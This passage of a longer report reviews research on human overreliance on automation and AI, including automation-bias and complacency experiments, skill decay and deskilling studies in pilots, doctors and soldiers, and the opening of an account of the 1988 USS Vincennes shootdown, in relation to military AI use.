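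The participants also decided alone, with nobody waiting for their answer. Kahn and colleagues note that an armed force could cause overreliance on AI by adopting procedures that instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who would overrule the machine in a 12-minute survey might not do so when she is required to accept its answer and her commander wants 50 targets by noon. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on whole teams, in which researchers could vary the orders as well as the advice.

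## Laboratory studies of how people monitor and check machines

An analyst whose software mislabels one item in a thousand has to keep checking for far longer than a 12-minute survey lasts. Psychologists began studying this kind of monitoring well before armed forces had today's AI. They usually sit people at a simulator for half an hour or more and count how many of the machine's failures each person notices.

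### The 1993 complacency experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Each person did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand. Software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, but it missed some, and the person had to catch those. For some people, the software detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

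After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose software varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. This fits the theory that people become complacent when tasks compete for their attention. The 20-minute delay matters because most of the West Point cadets had finished their whole experiment by then.

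People in the experiment monitored the software less well when its reliability was constant than when it changed. Some of the constant software was consistently poor, so the result doesn't quite show that people monitor better machines less well. People who know what to expect from a machine, good or bad, may settle into a fixed habit of checking it, which is harder when its performance changes every ten minutes.

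### Experts, practice and pairs

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also finds automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25 percent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

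Experience seems to affect the two kinds of error differently. In a 1998 study by some of the same researchers, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. But when software gave radiologists wrong advice about mammograms, the less experienced were more likely to follow it, although accuracy fell at every level of experience. This may be because expertise helps people recognise bad advice once they examine it, but doesn't help with things they never look at. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts over-rely on AI most in work slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Many of the operators in the Air Force's DASH 3 trial were in that position.

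The radiology result also complicates the attention theory. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer in scans or interpreting heart traces, but people with only one task did very well in the 1993 experiment. This may be because a person can spot a faulty gauge at a glance, whereas a scan takes effort to interpret even when it is the only task. Interpreting drone video is more like reading a scan than checking a gauge.

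Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. Relieving an analyst of other tasks should help with the weak form, because she will have more time to check the evidence. It may do little for the strong form if she trusts the software more than her own judgment.

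A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two analysts each catch 70 percent of the software's errors. If their misses are independent, together they catch 91 percent. But if both look only where the software has drawn a box, they will both miss a mortar it failed to mark, and the pair may do no better than one analyst.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

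Robotics researchers estimate this number from two times. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle can work without attention, and interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to deal with it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) starts from a formula first meant for ground robots, in which the number of vehicles one person can handle, known as fan-out, is

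*FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

If a drone can fly on its own for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle ten drones. A robot that someone steers the whole way has a neglect time (the time it can operate unattended) of zero, so one person can handle only one. Most Ukrainian ground-robot operators work this way.

An operator with ten of these drones is busy every minute, and the formula works only if the drones need her attention one at a time. If two need it at once, one has to wait, and its target may escape. The 2008 paper therefore considers waiting times too. It assumes that all the vehicles are alike, which makes the arithmetic simpler than it would be for a pilot flying her own fighter while directing two uncrewed ones.

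Controlling even one extra vehicle can make people worse at their main task if the vehicle needs constant attention. In one simulated gunnery experiment, participants detected an average of 13.6 targets when gunnery was their only task. When they also had to steer a ground robot by remote control, they detected 9.3, almost a third fewer.

More automation leaves people with less steering to do, but it can make them slower to switch tasks. In a simulated game of capture the flag, participants supervising four or eight semi-autonomous robots took longer to switch between kinds of task when the robots were more automated. The number of robots made no difference to this delay. A possible reason, based on Bainbridge's argument, is that people who have done less of the work need more time to catch up with it. Limiting the number of drones per operator would not address that problem.

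### Four hours with little to do

Operators can also have too little to do. An operator with only one of the drones in the example above is busy for a tenth of the time. Military drone missions are often monotonous, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) cites an earlier simulation of drone operation in which vigilance declined over time. It also describes a dispute about the cause. One side blames the dull displays typical of laboratories, which real control stations need not copy. The other thinks the decline will occur with any display, because automation turns an active controller into a monitor.

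In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) tested people for much longer than most researchers do. Her 39 participants each spent four hours supervising four simulated uncrewed vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Software failures spoiled the data from nine people. The remaining 30 had an average age of 23, and 43 percent of them had military experience.

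Hart designed the mission to be as dull as a real one. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one hidden target became detectable each hour. The software prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which she expected to keep them busy for 15, 10 or 5 percent of the time. The lowest level amounts to 12 minutes of work in four hours. Participants sat in a mock command centre in groups of three, each with a separate mission, and could talk, eat, read or use the internet while a camera recorded them.

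In line with Hart's experiment, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants spent almost half their time distracted. They became less able to keep their attention on the screen over the four hours, but they generally responded faster to the software's prompts, perhaps because of practice.

Distracted participants could still perform well. Hart found that people who paid more direct attention performed better, especially at tracking targets, but that low workload did not necessarily reduce performance. The second-best participant scored only 1 percent below the best despite being distracted for almost a third of the time. He looked back at regular intervals, often enough to help the software when necessary. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.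 Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently.

That conclusion depends heavily on the prompts. An operator who looks up whenever the software prompts her loses little by reading a magazine in between. If the software fails without prompting her, regular glances help only if the evidence is still on the screen when she next looks, and a lorry that crosses a road in 40 seconds may be gone by then. The advice is also based on the habits of a few people whom the researchers picked out after seeing the scores, and the same habits might have made other participants perform badly.

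Bored participants also did much more than the mission required, drifting towards a similar level of activity however often the software prompted them. The extra activity was associated with better results in finding and destroying targets, but it hindered the software's tracking. Thirty-three people had earlier used the same simulator in busier ten-minute sessions. When prompts came only every two minutes, even those who generally followed them revised the plan more often than prompted. If an armed force automates nearly all of a job, the operator may therefore interfere with a plan that was working.

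### Cognitive surrender

Language models need a different kind of checking, because no gauge shows when an answer is wrong and users can decide for each question whether to consult the model. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments on this at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, with 1,372 participants in total.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

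In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had the chatbot opened it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. They were also more confident than people without a chatbot (77 out of 100 compared with 65), and getting more wrong answers from it did not significantly reduce their confidence. Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

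The third experiment involved 450 people online. Some of them received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. The table shows the share of answers that were correct, including answers from people who had a chatbot but didn't open it.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
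| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The 80 percent figure makes the harm look larger than it was, because it covers only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot. Across all the questions for which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, people consulted it and followed its answer about 42 percent of the time. Many of them would have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that comes to mind first. Access to a wrong chatbot added about 14 errors per 100 questions compared with having no chatbot.

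The figures from the first experiment imply that access to the chatbot would raise the overall score if it was right more than about 36 percent of the time, assuming people behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy. By that measure, following it was often reasonable, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But a supervisor should worry about how poorly people distinguished the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

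Rewards and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected after consulting the chatbot, from 20 percent to 42 percent. But people who received them tried harder and scored higher on their own, so wrong chatbot answers lowered their scores more, by about 19 points compared with working alone, against about 12 points for the other group. Overall, a chatbot that was right half the time did not improve the average score of people with rewards and feedback, which was 63 percent with it and 64 percent without it.

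The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with no time limit did (72 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent), but the time limit made them less accurate overall. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the share of correct answers when the chatbot was wrong fell from 20 percent to 12 percent.

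These rates are far above the roughly 8 percent for West Point cadets, who had to answer before they saw the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before thinking about the question, and those who did may well have been the ones who were stuck. Staff officers with a language model are more like these participants than like the cadets, because they typically ask for a summary or a draft before writing their own.

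### Admitting ignorance and checking sources

Intelligence analysts sometimes have to report that they can't tell what an object is. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested whether AI discourages such answers, using a model that was usually wrong on the questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people without AI admitted ignorance 44 percent of the time and were right 27 percent of the time. People with AI advice admitted ignorance 3 percent of the time and were right 9 percent of the time. Paying them for accuracy raised these figures only to 8 percent and 16 percent.

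If both figures are shares of all questions, wrong answers rose from 29 percent to 88 percent. Most of that increase came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know. On a target list, an "unidentified" object usually leads to another look, while a wrong identification may lead to a strike. But using such a bad model made this an extreme test, and people with a better one would have had less reason to say they didn't know.

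The Wharton follow rates and these scores do not directly show whether anybody checked the answers. Someone can examine a wrong answer carefully and still find its explanation convincing, or accept a right answer without reading it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) therefore separates scepticism, verification and reliance when it compares earlier experiments, some of which recorded reliance but not verification.

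*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured checking more directly by logging when people clicked on links or ran searches while using a language model. The model marked its uncertainty at different levels of detail, from individual words to the whole answer, and the level of detail changed how much people checked. One participant skipped checking because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Groups that agreed with the AI more did not necessarily check less, so a commander can't tell whether officers are checking the software just by counting how often they disagree with it.

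People also check the wrong things. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests. An officer might likewise accept a summary because every paragraph cites a report, without opening any of the reports.

### How far the results apply to military work

The monitoring tasks are fairly close to military ones. Hart's participants, many of whom had served in the military, searched for and destroyed targets with the help of an automated planner. Trick questions such as the bat-and-ball problem are much less like staff work. The habit of accepting a plausible answer may carry over, but there is little reason to expect an intelligence officer who knows her subject to do so as often.

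Many of the other participants were members of the public or came from university laboratories. Singh, Tiwari and Singh studied complacency in 120 non-pilots using a flight simulation. These participants' lack of expertise matters less than it might, because the studies of pilots and radiologists suggest that expertise protects people only partly.

The low stakes in these experiments are harder to allow for. Offering people twenty cents and a lottery ticket made them reject more bad advice, so officers making decisions about lives might be more careful still. But participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* and the Wharton experiments answered only for themselves, while an officer also has to think about her superiors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), which planted false information in an editing task, raises the possibility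 that people in some fields defer to AI to protect themselves from blame, and not just to save effort. For them, higher stakes could increase reliance. Demand from superiors adds to the pressure to rely on AI. A former senior military official told Washington Technology, in *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, that the pressure to find more targets grows as a conflict goes on.

Experimenters also choose how often the machine fails, which limits what the results on feedback can show. Shaw and Nave's feedback worked when the chatbot was wrong half the time, so participants soon had evidence that it was unreliable. If a system were wrong once in a hundred answers, feedback would confirm 99 correct answers for each mistake it exposed, and could teach people to stop checking. In a war, an officer may never learn whether the software identified a target correctly.

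Most participants in the Wharton experiments never learned which answers were wrong, and those who received feedback rejected bad advice more often. Washington Technology also reports that the researchers found people relying on AI "even when they know it’s wrong", but the experiments don't show that.

Records from real users could settle some of these questions better than another laboratory study. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* suggests measuring how long people examine an AI's output and how quickly they accept it. A system such as Maven could log how many seconds pass between a label appearing and the analyst approving it, and the Pentagon could compare these times in the first and twentieth weeks of a deployment. Washington Technology found little evidence in March 2026 that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its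 users. The former official thought the urgency of deploying the models might be the reason.

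## Studies of skill loss when a task is no longer practised

An analyst who has grown careless about checking the software's labels can quickly correct this, but only if she still knows how to read the video herself. She may have lost that skill through lack of practice or, if she joined after the software arrived, never learned it. Researchers detect skill loss by retesting trained people later, but to find out whether people failed to learn a skill, they have to compare those who learned with the software against those who learned without it.

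### How fast unused skills fade

Most of the research is on skill decay, and much of it predates today's AI. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from about 50 earlier studies. Each study tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. The table gives the average change in score, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores were spread). A negative number means performance got worse.

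| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses are large but don't increase steadily with time. People tested one to three months after training had apparently lost less skill than people tested within a week. Skills don't improve through disuse, so this is probably because the studies at each interval used different people and different tasks. Half of the results come from the first week and only three from beyond a year, the period that matters most for an armed force that adopts software permanently.

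The article's summary gives the loss after more than a year as 1.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the figure in its table. A loss of that size puts the average person below about 92 percent of the scores that people had achieved at the end of training. Arthur and colleagues misinterpret it to mean that the average person performed at less than 92 percent of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound mild.

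People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making (1.15 standard deviations on average), than on physical tasks (0.75). An average trainee would drop to about the 13th percentile of the original scores on a cognitive task and the 23rd on a physical one. Losses were about three times as large when researchers measured accuracy (1.00) as when they measured speed (0.32). An analyst returning after a break might therefore work at close to her old pace but make more mistakes, although the accuracy and speed figures come from different studies.

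Performance fell by 2.07 standard deviations when the later test took place in a different setting from the training, compared with 0.94 in the same setting. The larger figure is based on only four results, but the direction is worrying for soldiers, who train in a classroom and may need the skill in a command post under fire. All these comparisons combine short and long gaps before the second test. If the gaps were longer in the studies of cognitive tasks, some of the difference between cognitive and physical tasks would be due to time.

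A newer analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), includes 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers only procedures with a physical component, such as assembling a weapon or inserting a breathing tube. Without regular use, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. A soldier whose accuracy rose from 40 to 80 percent in training would fall to about 60 percent after 6.5 months.

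These half-lives are averages over very different tasks. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the newer analysis, Tatel (2023) found that the length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy losses between studies. Long gaps were again scarce, with only 29 of 493 intervals exceeding six months. A commander who knows only that a unit hasn't practised for a year can predict that its performance will be worse but can't predict how much worse.

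Tatel also repeated the 1998 analysis using only studies of physical procedures from the same period. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, compared with the 1.01 that Arthur and colleagues had found for all kinds of task. The large early losses may have been mostly in mental tasks, although the difference could also be due to Tatel searching different databases. The newer analysis leaves out tasks such as visual search, so its half-lives do not apply to an analyst who reads imagery.

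People who have lost a skill usually regain it faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes a researcher who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained over 11 days. Another typist tested himself after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. An army that needs analysts who can work without AI would get them sooner by retraining people whose skill has decayed than by training people who never had it.

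### What soldiers forget

In *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills*, a review for the US Army, Goodwin (2006) found little evidence for many officers' belief that soldiers quickly forget how to use digital systems. Most of it was leaders' impressions and reports from exercises.

The best-known experiment trained 28 tank soldiers on an early digital system that sends maps and messages between vehicles. *Digital Procedural Skill Retention for Selected M1A2 Tank Inter-Vehicular Information System Tasks* reports that after 30 days, 52 percent fewer soldiers could create and send a map overlay, and 23 percent fewer could send a text report. These figures count soldiers who fell below a pass mark, although Goodwin's review describes them as drops in proficiency. A soldier passed on overlays by completing three of four tasks, so someone who went from three to two counted as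 having lost the skill. The 52 percent represents roughly a dozen people.

Goodwin, Leibrecht and colleagues later found a much smaller loss in *Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operating Skills among Infantry Captains Career Course Students* (2007). The 54 captains they tested took a two-day course on software that tracks vehicles and carries messages, then had no practice for eight weeks. Their score on practical tasks fell by only 10 percent, from an initial 72 percent. Scores showed no significant decline on ten of the thirteen tasks and fell by 19 to 24 percent on the other three. Most of the captains had already used the system in combat, so for them the course was partly a refresher.

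The captains' answers to written questions about the system didn't get worse. They still knew what the software was for when they could no longer find some of its functions. Goodwin and colleagues attributed some of the errors to a lack of memory cues and inattention to detail. An armed force that checks for skill decay with a written exam could easily miss it.

Cues may also explain why some tasks are forgotten faster than others. When a soldier takes a rifle apart, removing one part often reveals the next, so he has little to remember. A menu with six similar options gives him less help. McCluskey and Schmidt (1978), in *Skill Decay of Sixteen Common Tasks for MOS 11B and 11C*, tried to test this idea on infantrymen, using tasks that ranged from operating a machine gun to identifying a vehicle as friendly or hostile. They planned to retest the soldiers at intervals of two to thirteen weeks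 but could not produce reliable curves of skill loss. Other duties took priority, so it was hard to get the same soldiers back, and it was also hard to establish what practice they had had in the meantime. A year-long study of Maven Smart System users would have the same two problems.

Goodwin's review also describes a study of reservists recalled as combat engineers. Those who had left active duty more than four years earlier had forgotten no more than those who had left within the previous two years. Goodwin suggests that most of the forgetting had happened within the first two years. If so, the steady monthly decline in the 2025 analysis can't continue indefinitely, and a force that has gone two years without practice may lose little more skill if it waits longer.

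In research that Goodwin cites, how well people originally learned Spanish vocabulary predicted their recall up to 50 years later, and how well people learned a simulated flying task strongly predicted their later scores. Training people to a higher level usually doesn't slow the decline in their skill, but they start from a higher point. Recruits who learn less because software does part of the work would therefore still be behind years later, even if they forgot no faster than others.

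### Pilots who fly on automation

People in these retention studies did not practise the task at all, while an analyst who uses Maven still looks at imagery every day. Airline pilots are a closer comparison. They sit at the controls throughout a flight, but the autopilot and the navigation computer do most of the flying and navigating.

Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1978 review that found that, without rehearsal, pilots' memory for procedures such as starting an engine could decay to dangerous levels within weeks, while their ability to manoeuvre the aircraft barely declined over long periods. This is one reason pilots use checklists.

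The meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues appears to contradict this. Contrary to their prediction, people retained fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, better than continuous tasks. But their continuous category included both problem solving and tracking a moving target, so if people retain tracking skills but lose problem-solving skills, the average would hide the difference.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested manual and cognitive skills separately by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument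 had failed.

The pilots who had more trouble with these mental tasks also tended to let their minds wander more while the automation was flying. This suggests that supervision can preserve a mental skill if the supervisor keeps thinking about the task, but some pilots may also just be less attentive, with or without an autopilot. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they had no record of how well the same pilots had navigated years earlier.

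Hand-flying skills can also fade without practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two studies may have reached different results because they applied different standards, since a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still keep the aircraft safe.

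A military drone operator who takes over when the software fails is likely to have the same uneven skills. She may steer the aircraft competently but be unsure where it is and why the software failed. An exercise that tested only her steering would miss this uncertainty, which is the more dangerous weakness.

### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

Doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel do a task much like that of an analyst searching drone video. As the camera moves along the bowel, software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the boxes.

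The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. After adjustment for other recorded differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

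This is stronger evidence of harm to real work than any simulation, because it comes from real patients, for whom a missed adenoma can be fatal. But it doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. TinyFish's *competence has a carrying cost*, a newsletter article that links the study to research on driving and skill retention, notes that the design was retrospective and that other factors may have contributed. The patients in the second period may have been healthier in ways the records don't show, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison group of doctors who never received AI would have helped rule out such causes, because anything that affected every clinic would also have affected their results.

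Even if AI caused the fall, it may have changed the doctors' attention more than their ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill developed over thousands of examinations, particularly for doctors who still practised it without AI on some days. They may have become used to waiting for the AI's box to appear. That habit would fade much sooner than lost expertise would return, so retesting the same doctors a few weeks after removing the AI could distinguish the two.

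Either cause would be a problem for an armed force when its software failed. If an analyst's unaided detection fell by a fifth, as the doctors' did, she would find 48 objects instead of 60.

### Learning a task with AI from the start

The Polish doctors had already learned their skills, so studies of failure to acquire a skill need different subjects. Researchers have been able to study this with randomised experiments, which are much better at isolating the effect of AI.

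*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 software developers were asked to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the others, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

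That last result is worrying if people are expected to supervise AI, because finding errors is the programming skill a supervisor most needs, and the developers who used AI learned it least well. One reason may be that people who write code by hand make more mistakes and learn what mistakes look like by fixing them. Similarly, a recruit who has searched raw video and mistaken a tractor for a missile launcher a few times will probably recognise the same mistake when software makes it.

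The experiment measured what people had learned from a single session, minutes after it ended, so it cannot show whether those who used AI would have caught up with more practice or fallen further behind. Not all the developers who used AI learned little. Those who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better on the quiz than those who simply had it write the code.

A larger experiment in Turkey had a similar result. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some secondary-school students access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly but scored 17 percent lower in a later exam taken without it. The harm was not visible in their practice results, and a version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed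 it.

A headquarters could make the same mistake with its junior officers. A lieutenant might spend her first two years maintaining a fuel estimate with software and produce better estimates than any lieutenant before her. Her commander would have no reason to suspect that she couldn't produce one alone. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who learn a task with AI may never build the foundations for the expertise they need to take over when the machine fails.

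Neither experiment involved soldiers, and both studied short periods of learning rather than whole careers. But participants were randomly assigned, so the results are hard to attribute to prior differences between the groups, and the mechanism is not specific to programming or algebra. The evidence that AI can stop people learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget, although it covers a much shorter time.

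### Surveys and brain recordings

Jolakoski and colleagues describe a survey by Gerlich in which people who used AI more also handed over more mental work and scored lower on critical thinking. The survey measured each person only once, so it can't show that anyone's thinking got worse. People who find critical thinking difficult may turn to AI more often, or something else, such as education, may affect both AI use and critical thinking.

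In another study that Jolakoski and colleagues describe, Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 adults write essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at quoting their own essays immediately afterwards, and brain recordings showed less connectivity between regions while they wrote. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that such recordings may be a way to measure the cognitive drawbacks of AI.

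Jolakoski and colleagues are more cautious, with good reason. A person who writes less of an essay will remember less of it and will probably use less of her brain in the process, but neither effect shows that she has lost the ability to write. Only 18 of the participants returned to write in the other condition. According to a review that Jolakoski and colleagues cite, evidence on generative AI still consists mostly of short-term and correlational studies.

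### Navigation by the stars

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which means working out a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. The Academy brought back brief lessons in 2015, when officers worried that an enemy could jam or attack the satellites.

Both kinds of skill loss were present by then. An officer who had learned to use a sextant in 1990 and had hardly touched one since had lost some of his skill, but might have needed only a few evenings of practice to recover it. One who graduated in 2005 had never acquired the skill, unless he had learned elsewhere, and needed a course from the beginning. The lessons for new midshipmen didn't help either officer.

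There was a plausible case for dropping the lessons. By the break-even reasoning in the theories of offloading, a navy should give up a skill if the machine is almost always available and failures do little harm. The threat to the satellites then changed, and the Navy restored the lessons based on its judgement of that threat. Its decision doesn't provide an estimate of how fast navigators lose their skill.

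Celestial navigation was also unusually easy to restore. It has a settled method and textbooks that don't go out of date, and students can check their answers against a satellite receiver. No textbook teaches an analyst what a normal evening in a particular town looks like. The Academy also knew it had stopped teaching celestial navigation, because it had to decide to remove the subject from the timetable. Analysts learn to read video largely by doing it, so they can lose that practice when new software arrives, even if nobody decided to end it.

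### Moral deskilling

Some philosophers and officers fear that AI will weaken moral judgement as well as technical skill. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this "moral deskilling" and applied the idea to the military, among other fields. She argued that people learn to make good moral decisions through practice, much as they learn other skills, and that technology can take that practice away. She also allowed that technology might improve moral skill, for example by giving people more opportunity to exercise it.

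Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, apply the idea to commanders who use decision-support systems. They start from Aristotle's claim that practical wisdom comes from experience and deliberation and can't be reduced to rules. Deliberating and deferring both form habits, so a commander who repeatedly defers to software under time pressure gets used to deferring and becomes worse at noticing what matters morally in a particular case. On this view the harm occurs even when the software is right, so making it more accurate wouldn't prevent it. They don't oppose using AI, and add that a commander who routinely ignores a tool that could improve his decisions may lack prudence.

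The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that officers develop this ability by repeatedly exercising independent judgement, and that AI takes away the conditions for doing so. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. West Point cadets did so only about 8 percent of the time in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues. Accepting bad advice also doesn't show that someone has lost judgement, since people can do it on their first day with a new system.

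The argument also requires that the old way of working gave commanders good moral practice. Practice builds skill best when people find out whether they were right, but an officer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the building. A commander who approved targets from a tired human staff, late at night and with little time for each one, may also have been forming bad habits. If software saved him an hour and he spent it asking about the people near a target, he would get more moral practice than before.

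Ringquist and Thompson discuss Israel's use of AI in Gaza as an example of faster decisions. They do not measure moral deskilling, and they state that they do not address whether the commanders involved lost any moral skill. Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about decisions on whether to go to war, treats deskilling as a risk to investigate. He proposes research on whether education, people assigned to challenge assumptions, and institutions with audit trails could reduce it.

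Researchers could in principle test this directly by giving officers written cases in which an important moral detail, such as a wedding announcement in an intercepted message, appears in the evidence but not in the software's summary. They would count how many officers raised the detail, then test them again after a year of using the software, alongside similar officers who hadn't used it. The hard part would be agreeing on which details a good officer should notice, though military lawyers and instructors already make such judgements when they mark exercises.

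### Following military users over time

None of the studies described here followed military users of AI over time. The closest are the Army's tests of captains and tank crews, which lasted eight weeks at most and involved conventional software. Those soldiers also stopped using the software between tests, whereas the worry about AI is that people use it constantly and stop doing the work themselves.

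Researchers can no longer measure skill decay from the start in the many thousands of people who already use Maven, unless someone recorded how well they worked beforehand. They can still compare analysts who learned on raw video with those who have only known the software, but the first group is shrinking. An analyst who joined the year before Project Maven began had served for ten years by 2026, and many who joined with her will have left.

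## Three accident investigations (Vincennes, Patriot, Minab)

Nobody has followed military users of AI over time, so the fullest accounts of people relying on military machines come from accidents. The people involved were under pressure that no experimenter could create, and investigators can often reconstruct what a screen showed, who said what and how long they had to decide. Three American cases are especially useful. In 1988 a cruiser shot down an airliner, in 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and in 2026 a missile strike hit an Iranian school. Only the last involved AI of today's kind, but the crews in the other two had much the same job as a Maven user, judging a machine's output quickly and deciding whether to fire.

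### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar data, gives each contact a track number and helps the crew aim missiles. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

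Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the military investigation. His report, which the Pentagon released in edited form that August, relies heavily on the data that Aegis recorded. The recordings show that the aircraft climbed steadily and that its transponder sent the code of an ordinary civil flight. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several of them thought it was descending towards the ship.

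The belief seems to have begun with a reading that belonged to another aircraft. Transponders answer radio challenges with codes, including a type that only military aircraft use. The sailor responsible for identification had set his equipment to challenge aircraft near the airfield. The setting didn't follow the airliner automatically as it flew away, and he left it unchanged for about 90 seconds. He reported a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. Fogarty thought the sailor had probably picked it up from an aircraft still at Bandar Abbas.

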